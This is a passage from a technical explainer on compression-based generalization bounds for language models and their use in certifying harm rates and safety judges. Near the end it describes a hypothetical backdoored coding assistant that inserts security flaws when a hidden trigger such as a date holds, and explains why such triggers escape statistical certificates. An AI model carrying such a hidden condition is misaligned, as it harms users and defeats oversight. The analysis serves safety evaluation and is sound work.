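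They also trained models with up to 849 million parameters and concluded that larger models generalize better, but their evidence is weak. The larger models' bounds on log loss were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits better than the smallest model's. The smallest model had the lowest bounds on how often the correct token is missing from the model's ten or hundred most probable guesses. But they tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so the larger ones could probably have done better.

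### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size in its bound, instead of the far smaller number of documents. The proof doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

Take one fixed model and go through the training text in order. At each position, compute the model's expected loss on the next token given everything before it, and subtract its actual loss. These differences can depend on one another, but each has an average of zero whatever came before. They behave like the winnings in a fair game whose player may set each stake after seeing the earlier rounds. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such a sequence much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent quantities. The rest of the proof shares out the failure probability by prior weight,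 as before, and gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\middle|\,x_{<i}\right]\le\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of tokens and $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$.

The left-hand side is the average loss when we keep every context from the training text and redraw only the next token, rather than the true risk, so the bound does not extend to new contexts. In some applications, this average loss is exactly the quantity of interest. Biologists who design antibodies, for instance, start from a known sequence and ask the model for changes to it. For ordinary text, Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still meaningful because most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well merely by remembering the one it saw. Across four sizes of GPT-2, their estimate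 of it also correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, since any measure that improves steadily with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy across these four models.

With billions of examples, extreme compression makes the bound worse. On OpenWebText, SubLoRA gave a bound of 10.49 bits, while the publicly released 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in the ordinary way, reached 7.61 bits with quantization alone. Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few values so that it takes only a few bits to store.

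The same approach worked for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters. The sample was Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits per token with LLaMA2's vocabulary. The table gives the bounds in bits per token.

| Model | 2 bits per parameter | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
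| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

(The paper's shorter table has 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bits, which is close to the 6.40 that its full table gives for the chat version.)

The largest model has the worst bound, although it fits the text best. At 2 bits per parameter and a loss range of about 18 bits, the penalty is roughly 1.2 bits per token for 7 billion parameters and 3.6 for 70 billion. The models' training losses differ by only a few tenths of a bit, which is too little to offset the larger penalty. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text LLaMA2 was trained on, but that does not affect the bound, because the description contains the whole model, not just an update to it.

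The quantized GPT-2 wrote far better text than the SubLoRA model. A printed sample reads like a news report about a study of inflammation and the brain. It is grammatical, though it lists Alzheimer's disease twice and quotes a researcher from a centre for "Bioethomics". A model with low log loss tends to produce plausible wording, but the bound on that loss does not limit how often the text is false.

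Comparing language models with Markov chains helps show what a model needs to achieve these numbers. A Markov chain of order $k$ predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last $k$ tokens in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for such chains and for versions of GPT-2 limited to the same short context.

| Tokens of context | Bound for GPT-2 (bits) | Bound for a Markov chain (bits) |
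|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | not computed |

A table of word frequencies gets a bound of 11.3 bits, which is better than the SubLoRA model's 12.12, although the SubLoRA bound was for whole new documents. No Markov chain came near 7.6 bits, because the table of counts grows too fast with the length of the context. A model with that bound must encode regularities that take less space to store than the counts do. Even so, most of its gain over guessing comes from the last four tokens of context.

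### How the gap changes with scale

Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training text together. For a given computing budget, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, and researchers call models trained in this proportion compute-optimal. If each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, these models all have the same description length per token, so the penalty in the token-level bound would be the same at any model size.

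*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) improves the bound by measuring how much the losses vary instead of assuming the worst case throughout. Let $D$ be the number of training tokens and define the complexity per token as

$$C=\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(|K|/\eta)}{D},$$

where $|K|$ is the number of values that the user tries for a tuning parameter, 1,000 in the experiments. With losses in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the bound for the quantized and smoothed model is

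$$R_{sq}\le\hat R_h+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R_h).$$

Here $\hat R_h$ is the empirical risk of the original model and $\hat R_q$ is that of the quantized model. $\Sigma$ measures how widely the actual losses scatter around the losses that the model's own probabilities imply. The sizes in the following table are for a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, so $C$ is about 0.10.

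| Term | Source of the cost | Size (nats per token) | Change with scale at a fixed number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | description length times the loss of random guessing | 1.1 | none |
| $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | variation of the loss | 0.1 | falls towards a floor |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | smoothing | 0.5 | none |
| $\hat R_q-\hat R_h$ | damage from quantization | 0.1 | falls |

The penalty totals about 1.8 nats. The empirical risk is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of nearly 11. At the same complexity, Azuma's inequality alone would give a penalty of about 3 nats. The improvement comes mainly from the largest term, which is now proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$.

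The experiments used models quantized to 4 bits per parameter from Pythia, an open family whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The variation $\Sigma$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $0.27+8337\,N^{-0.54}$, from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. Quantization also did less damage to larger models, but the largest, with 12 billion parameters, failed to quantize properly and was left out. The terms that don't change with scale add up to about 2 nats at 4 bits per parameter, so the gap can't shrink below that unless larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

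There is some reason to think that they do. Prequential coding stores a model by storing its training data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a batch of text using the model's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it before the next batch. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model, however many parameters the model has. Subtracting the bits that the trained model would need to encode the same data from the total sent leaves an estimate of the information in the model alone. For Pythia, this estimate grew only as about the square root of the number of parameters. However, the subtraction does not produce a code for the model that a receiver could decode, so the estimate does not support a rigorous bound.

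### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) turned this idea into a valid code. Prequential coding is wasteful because it encodes the exact training text, including details no model could predict. Another random sample of similar text would have trained the model just as well. Requential coding therefore trains a "student" model on text the student generates itself, while a "teacher" model, which learns from real data, determines which of this text to use. The procedure repeats the following steps.

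1. The encoder and the decoder hold identical copies of the student and the same random seed. From these, either of them can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of text.
2. The encoder compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the candidates. It accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder records the number of the accepted candidate. The decoder uses it to regenerate the batch and never needs the teacher.
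4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the batch. The teacher trains on more real data.

Suppose the student's distribution $P$ gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, and the teacher's distribution $Q$ gives them 75% and 25%. The encoder accepts every candidate "cat" but only a third of the candidate "dogs", so the accepted words have the teacher's proportions. Encoding a particular sequence drawn from the teacher would take 0.81 bits per word. Encoding only which candidates the encoder selects takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.19$ bits per word if it selects long batches at once. If the two distributions were identical, the encoder would always accept the first candidate, and the encoding would take close to zero bits.

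The description length is the sum of these divergences over training, plus a small overhead for each batch. It depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, not on the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues shorten the description further by averaging the teacher over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then train the teacher on real data until its loss returns to its earlier level. This usually leaves a teacher that is just as good but closer to the student.

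Nobody has produced such a file for a large model, because finding an acceptable candidate takes about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ attempts. At one bit per parameter, the code for a model with 100 million parameters averages 25,000 bits per step over 4,000 training steps, and no computer could search through $2^{25{,}000}$ batches. The experiments instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. This is enough for a bound, since the proof only requires that a code of this length exist. An actual code's length would vary randomly, but for one model with 100 million parameters, the estimated variation was below 1% of the total with 99% probability.

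When comparing requential coding with 4-bit quantization, Qiu and colleagues assumed that quantization does no damage to the model, which gives it an unrealistic advantage. Requential coding still gave shorter codes for models with 100 million parameters trained on web text and on images, and tighter bounds for compute-optimal language models with up to about a billion parameters. Its codes took roughly one bit per parameter. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, going from four bits per parameter to one reduces the sum of $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ from 2.0 nats to 0.6.

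The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, so the certified gap shrank with scale. The gap would vanish if the trend continued indefinitely, but the curve was fitted to five model sizes for each dataset. With the loss held fixed, larger models had shorter codes in total. An ensemble of eight models, which averages their predictions, also took fewer bits to reach a given loss than one model did.

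### Reinforcement learning

All the bounds so far concern predicting existing text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes an answer and a program checks it, for example by running code the model wrote. Zhu and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of parameters. Since a higher reward is better, their result is a lower bound on accuracy.

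The model chooses its tokens at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The proof separates this randomness from the model. Instead of drawing a token from the model's probabilities, one can add random numbers from a suitable distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the model's scores and take the token with the highest total. The chances are the same, but the answer is now a fixed function of the question and the random numbers, and neither of those depends on the model. With $m$ questions and $k$ answers to each, the penalty is

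$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+2\ln L(h)+\ln(2/\eta)}{2m}}.$$

With 64 answers per question, the model's randomness increases the penalty by only an eighth.

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as the base model. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA update. Then they trained a student that can differ from the base model in only 3,984 numbers, 16 for each of 249 components. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal for every token, which gives much more information than a single score for the whole answer. Without this distillation step, the bounds were 15 points lower on average. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five levels. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

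The last column of the table follows from their formula at a failure probability of 5%. It includes 2.2 points for estimating the accuracy on a random subset of 4,096 questions.

| Domain | Training questions | Description length (bits) | Distance from the student's accuracy to the bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
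| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The bounds were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The largest margin over the base model was for database queries, where the base model got only about 5% right. Part of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the checker rejected any query outside the prescribed tags.

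Like any certificate for an update, this one requires the base model to be independent of the training questions, which is doubtful here. Many of the questions come from public collections such as MMLU and ARC, which are years older than Qwen3.5-4B, so the base model may already have learned from them. The paper's separate theorem for questions from a different distribution requires new labelled examples.

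### Which model the certificate covers

A certificate holds for the exact model that the decoder would rebuild, which is often not the model that people use.

| Work | Model covered | Quantity limited |
|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, with documents | a model trained in SubLoRA form, rounded and smoothed | loss on new documents |
| Lotfi and colleagues, with tokens | a released model after quantization and smoothing | loss on redrawn tokens in training contexts |
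| *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* | a Pythia model after quantization and smoothing | loss on redrawn tokens in training contexts |
| Qiu and colleagues | the student after smoothing | loss on redrawn tokens in training contexts |
| Zhu and colleagues | the student with its rounded update | accuracy on new questions |

Smoothing changes the model substantially. In the bound for compute-optimal models, the best $\alpha$ is approximately $C/(1+C)$, or about 12% at 4 bits per parameter. In text generated from the smoothed model, about one token in eight would be completely random. The fluent GPT-2 sample has no such tokens, so it presumably came from the quantized model without smoothing. Bounds on the error rate need no smoothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so they apply to the quantized model itself. For LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per parameter, the bound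 on the top-1 error is 47.55%.

A developer can make the guarantee cover the deployed model by deploying the same model that was certified. This is realistic for a quantized LLaMA2, since people already use such models to save memory. It is less attractive for a distilled student that has lost up to 16% of its teacher's accuracy.

### Do the bounds explain generalization?

In the reinforcement-learning experiments too, a held-out test would have been a better way to certify the student's accuracy. Keeping 4,096 questions out of training would have given a lower bound about 2 points below that accuracy, instead of 6 to 11 points below. Much of the interest in compression bounds therefore depends on whether they also explain why large models work on new data.

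Wilson holds that they do. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues argued that neural networks were not simple by any known formal measure, since they can also fit random labels. Wilson answers that description length is such a measure, because a network that could represent noise can still have a short description after training on real data. An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues fits this view. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that followed simple rules and on random sequences, then quantized the models more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones, so the part of a model that survives compression seems to capture regularities.

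The theorem doesn't explain why training produces models with short descriptions, so a sceptic can accept every bound and still reject it as an explanation of why the models generalize. Some proponents of the bounds concede this. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* acknowledges that its argument from the training curve falls short of explaining why the complexity is low, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger models compress more. Wilson tentatively suggests that as networks grow, solutions that tolerate small changes to their parameters make up a larger share of all possible solutions, so training is more likely to find one.

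The bounds also depend on the skill of whoever computes them. The bound for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters went from a vacuous 70.76 bits to 12.12 and then to 7.61 within about a year, mostly because researchers changed how they compressed the models and counted the examples. With 2-bit quantization, the bound is better for LLaMA2-7B than for LLaMA2-70B, although the larger model predicts text better. A bound that explains generalization should not reverse that order. Qiu and colleagues attribute such failures to weak compression, and in their experiments both the bounds and the measured test loss improved with model size. This strengthens Wilson's case for models of up to a billion parameters, but nobody has yet published the same comparison for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

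## How to certify a harm rate or a safety classifier

The compression bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so the loss can measure harm instead of accuracy. Suppose the loss is 1 if a model's output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The true risk is then the harm rate, which is the probability of a harmful output on a new prompt drawn from the sampling distribution. The theorem gives an upper bound on this rate, which is the closest it comes to a safety guarantee.

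The reinforcement-learning bound of Zhu and colleagues could be adapted to certify a harm rate. They used a program to check each answer and bounded the share of correct ones. The same calculation would bound the share of harmful answers if a harm classifier replaced the checker.

### Choosing the loss

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of a failure, the rate of an event per token or per hour, and the expected severity of failures as separate targets. The 0–1 loss covers only the probability. To cover severity, the user can score each output from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible outcome) and bound the average score.

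A developer who compresses a model that has already passed its safety tests may only want to know what the compression made worse. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) bounds this "damage", which for each input is the increase in loss over a reference model, or zero if the loss fell. If compression makes ten answers in a thousand harmful and ten others harmless, the harm rate stays the same but the average damage is 1%.

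### Certifying a safety judge

Lamb and colleagues certify a judge, a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Developers use such judges to decide whether to block a response. The loss is 1 if the judge's label differs from the human label, so the certificate bounds how often the judge is wrong, not how often the other model, the generator, produces something harmful.

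The study adapted five guardrail models, which are language models already trained to judge safety. Two were Meta's Llama Guard 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and three were Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The study used four public datasets. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with responses from ten open models. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts. The responses in Aegis 2.0 come from Mistral-7B, and those in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B.

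An ordinary LoRA update took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. Even on BeaverTails, the largest dataset, that is between 2.7 and 93 bits per example, so every LoRA certificate was vacuous. Lamb and colleagues therefore used a much smaller kind of update, which changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W=W_0+v\,U\Sigma P V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the four most important directions of $W_0$, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that mixes them. Training adjusts only the number $v$, which all the matrices in a layer share. The smallest version is the 80-bit update from the earlier examples, which would take 576 bits with the usual practice of storing a separate scale for each layer. Some of the certified updates used up to four numbers per layer or 4 bits per number. The full description also includes the random seed and the chosen configuration.

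The table gives the range over the five models for the 0–1 loss, at a failure probability of 5%.

| Dataset | Examples | Certified bound, small update | Test error, small update | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
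| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

All the bounds for the small update are below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. On BeaverTails they are within 2 percentage points of the measured error, so improving them substantially would require a better classifier rather than more data. The update's description length mattered more than the model's size. In all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss, the kind of update with the shortest description had the tightest certificate.

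But the ordinary LoRA judges, which have no useful certificate, made fewer mistakes on every dataset, so their vacuous bounds are not a sign of overfitting. With the small update, the error rate of Llama Guard 3 1B on Aegis rose from 11.8% to 28.2%, although Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight. A developer who insists on such a certificate may deploy a less accurate judge.

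An 80-bit update also can't contain much knowledge about safety, so nearly all of the judge's ability comes from the guardrail model, which must be independent of the sample. Lamb and colleagues know of no benchmark data in the guardrail models' training sets, but the benchmarks are public.

They also certified the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). This loss matters when a developer blocks responses whose stated probability is above some threshold. A judge that always answered 50% would have a Brier loss of 0.25. The certificates for BeaverTails, between 0.13 and 0.16, are well below that. Those for Egida, between 0.31 and 0.34, are above it, so they are vacuous by this standard.

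Total error can be a misleading measure of a safety judge. If only 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error of 1%. A better loss is 1 when the judge approves a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the bound on that loss is 2% and 10% of responses are harmful, the judge misses at most a fifth of the harmful ones.

The method also works for judges that developers adapt with instructions instead of training. Instructions written before the developer sees the sample add no bits to the description length. If the developer picks the wording that does best on the sample, the wording counts towards that length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 100 tokens of instructions take about 1,700 bits.

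### Changes that void the certificate

The certificate applies to one distribution of prompt–response pairs. That distribution may include adversarial prompts and long conversations, but it has to stay the same. Lamb and colleagues list the changes after which a developer must compute a new certificate:

- a different generator, even if it is one of the ten models whose pooled responses make up Egida
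- different decoding settings, which control how randomly the generator picks its tokens
- a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the generator receives
- a different distribution of prompts.

Changes to the judge also matter and can be easy to overlook. Eamaz and Soltanalian point out that the numerical precision of a model's activations and cache (stored intermediate results) affects what the model computes, even if its weights stay the same. A certificate should therefore specify these settings.

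These conditions are demanding because developers replace their generators often. Mistral-7B and Alpaca-7B date from 2023, so the Aegis and BeaverTails certificates do not cover a judge's performance on responses from current models. Computing a new certificate takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. If the judge stays the same, the new sample is a held-out test, so the bound no longer includes the description length.

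### Comparison with a held-out test

Lamb and colleagues compared their compression bounds with bounds from ordinary held-out tests, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data for the tests. When they held out very little, the compression bound was tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter at about 10% of the data on Egida (roughly 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (roughly 130), and at about 1% on Aegis (roughly 290). On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

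A held-out test can also certify the more accurate judges. An ordinary LoRA update of the smallest Qwen3Guard model misclassified 8.7% of Egida's 196 test examples. Seeger's form without the description length gives an error bound of about 16%, even after correcting for the choice of the best of six configurations. The compression certificate for the small update of the same model is 36.7%.

The compression bound is most useful when labels are so scarce that setting aside even a hundred would noticeably hurt training. Lamb and colleagues also argue that it is more informative than a held-out bound, which ignores the length of the update, but that extra information had limited practical value in their own results. When they used the certificate to choose among updates of one model, the average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they chose by held-out error.

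*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds a held-out test into training. The algorithm splits the prompts into two parts and uses one to train a model to be helpful while keeping a harm score low. It uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average harm score. It returns the model only if the bound is at or below a threshold, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

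The guarantee depends heavily on the harm score, which comes from another model trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people consider more harmful. This training uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A threshold of zero therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. Very harmless responses can also offset harmful ones in the average, because scores can be negative.

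### Certifying that a harm is rare

An error of 17% may be tolerable in a judge that is one safeguard among several. The target for serious harms is far lower, and the best possible evidence is a sample with no failures. At $\eta=0.05$, the bound derived earlier for zero empirical risk is about $58/n$ for an 80-bit update and about $3/n$ for a held-out test.

| Description length | Examples needed to certify 1 harm in 10,000 | Examples needed to certify 1 harm in a million |
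|---|---|---|
| none (held-out test) | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 80 bits | 585,000 | 58 million |
| 800,000 bits | 5.5 billion | 555 billion |

With one failure in the sample, certifying a harm rate of one in a million requires more examples, about 4.7 million for the held-out test and 63 million for the 80-bit update. A sample without failures is also likely only if the model is much safer than the certified rate. For a 90% chance of no failures in 58 million examples, the model's true harm rate must be below about one in 550 million.

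*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applied the held-out calculation to school mathematics problems, where a program can generate endless variations and check the answers. Some models made no mistakes in a million attempts at one type of problem. The exact upper bound on their failure rate at the stricter 99% confidence level was still 5.3 in a million.

Harm is harder to check than arithmetic. Nobody is likely to pay people to label 58 million responses, and an automatic judge makes mistakes. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 responses, people would have to review about 5,800 alarms. Missing harm is more serious, because if the judge consistently fails to recognize some kind of harm, those responses count as safe however large the sample is.

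### Estimating very small probabilities

Several groups published methods in 2026 for estimating harm rates that are too low to measure by direct sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much ordinary testing misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable token. When it chose tokens at random and generated 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

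Their method for estimating such probabilities with fewer samples is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a response $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ is its probability under the unsafe one, the estimate from $k$ responses is

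$$\hat p_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathrm{harm}(x_i),$$

where $\mathrm{harm}(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. For example, if the original model gives some harmful response once in a million times and the unsafe version gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a harm. The estimates agreed with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Probabilities of around one in 10,000 took only 500.

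Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the weights of the altered model, a method that requires no examples of the rare event. They tested it on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its probability was below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The precision was modest. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, an average of 95% of the estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

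Other methods keep the original model and concentrate the sampling where failures seem likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished responses may lead to the rare event, and concentrates the sampling on those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples the activations themselves.

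The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's responses. It keeps the prompts with, say, the worst 10% of responses, generates variations of them, keeps the worst 10% again, and so on. If a fifth of the prompts reach the target level of severity after three such rounds, the probability of a response that severe is about $0.1^3\times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues used this method to measure how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

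All these results are estimates, not upper bounds. The main danger with importance sampling is that the altered model may rarely give some kind of harmful response. The sample will then usually miss it, and the estimate will be too low. A certificate needs so many examples because it has to allow for failures that nobody has found.

It is much easier to prove that a harm rate is above some level than to prove that it is below one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and explore the tree of possible responses, starting with the branches that look likely to become harmful. The model gives the exact probability of each branch, so the total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a guaranteed lower bound. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any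 response that named one of three acids as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling could only place the probability of harm between 0 and 5.2%, while the search proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million. A lower bound like this can show that a model fails a safety requirement, but not that it meets one.

### Average harm and the worst case

An average rate is a sensible target for frequent, minor harms such as rude replies, because the harms add up, but it is much less suitable when a single failure could be catastrophic. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's production database. If a billion people each run such an agent once, a failure probability of one in a billion means about one failure. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, the rate must be below about one in 100 billion. Certifying that rate with no observed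 failures would take 300 billion held-out examples, or 5.8 trillion for an 80-bit update.

Weighting harms by severity doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one catastrophe is as bad as a million minor harms, so a catastrophe scores 1 and a minor harm scores one millionth. After 58 million examples with no harm, the bound for an 80-bit update limits the expected score to one millionth, which is as bad as a minor harm on every use. The limit is this high because the sample can't rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a million uses.

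An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed over prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%.

They therefore propose asking how likely it is that at least one of the next $n$ queries has a harm probability above some threshold $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries at or below the threshold, the answer is

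$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 10,000 has a harm probability above 10%, a sample of 50,000 queries has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such query. In their experiment, 30% of the reworded requests were enough to predict this chance accurately for the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because versions of the same request could fall in both groups.

A bound on the average harm rate is the same whether every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk or the model fails every time on one prompt in a million. In the second case, anyone who discovers that prompt can cause the failure at will.

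## Why a low bound leaves motives and off-distribution behaviour open

The true risk covers only harms on prompts that the sampling distribution can produce. This includes a harm that occurs on one prompt in a million, which a large enough sample can reveal. If a harm occurs only on prompts the distribution never produces, no sample from it can reveal the harm, and tightening the bound does not help.

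### Two models with the same bound

Let $h$ be a coding assistant that writes sound code for every request. Let $h'$ be an assistant that gives the same answers unless some condition $c$ holds, in which case it inserts a security flaw. The condition could be that the year is 2030 or later, or that the code belongs to a particular bank. In symbols,

$$h'(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } c(x) \text{ is false}\\ g(x) & \text{if } c(x) \text{ is true,}\end{cases}$$

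where $g$ is the harmful behaviour. If the sampling distribution never produces an input on which $c$ holds, the two assistants agree on the whole sample and on every fresh example from the same distribution. Their empirical risks are equal, and so are their true risks.

Their descriptions can differ, because a description of $h'$ may have to contain the condition and the harmful behaviour as well as everything in $h$. Suppose these additions take 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text. So little can be enough because $h$ probably already encodes what a security flaw looks like, in order to avoid writing one. If $h$ takes 100 million bits and the sample has a billion examples, the penalties at $\eta=0.05$ are

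$$\sqrt{\frac{100{,}000{,}000\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 10^9}}\approx 0.1861649 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{100{,}001{,}000\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 10^9}}\approx 0.1861658.$$

They differ by about one millionth. If each assistant gets 2% of the sample wrong, each has a bound of 20.6%, and both bounds hold. Even if the harmful behaviour took a million bits to describe, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the bound.

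The difference can disappear in quantized models. At 2 bits per parameter, all networks with the same architecture take up the same space, unless a further compression step shortens some of them. Without that step, if somebody installs the condition by changing existing parameters, the file for $h'$ is as long as the file for $h$.

More data doesn't help distinguish the two assistants either, because as the sample grows, both penalties shrink towards zero and both bounds approach the true risk that the assistants share. An ordinary held-out test has the same limitation.

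An extra 1,000 bits matter when the sample is small. They would raise the penalty from 0.19 to 0.69 for the 80-bit judges that Lamb and colleagues certified on 792 examples. A tight certificate for such a judge therefore makes it unlikely that the update contains a hidden condition, but it doesn't rule out one in the original guardrail model. If somebody had planted a condition there beforehand, without using the sample, the certificate would be just as tight, because that model is part of the decoder.

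The condition doesn't have to be completely absent from training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually call for the same behaviour. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ of the average reward. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may accept this mouse. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

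Suppose the goals conflict in 1% of the training mazes but in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, and that ignoring the cheese gives a loss above 0.5 each time. The mouse's average loss from these conflicts is then at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 afterwards. A difference of 0.01 is also far smaller than the penalty of 0.186 in the coding assistant example.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an ideal version prevents the failure, and practical versions made it less common in their experiments. The proof covers only mazes that the adversary can generate, and it requires the reward to be correct in them. Developers can't use the method against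 a condition they can't reproduce, such as a particular date, if the model can tell that the date it is shown is false.

### Untested inputs and unseen reasons

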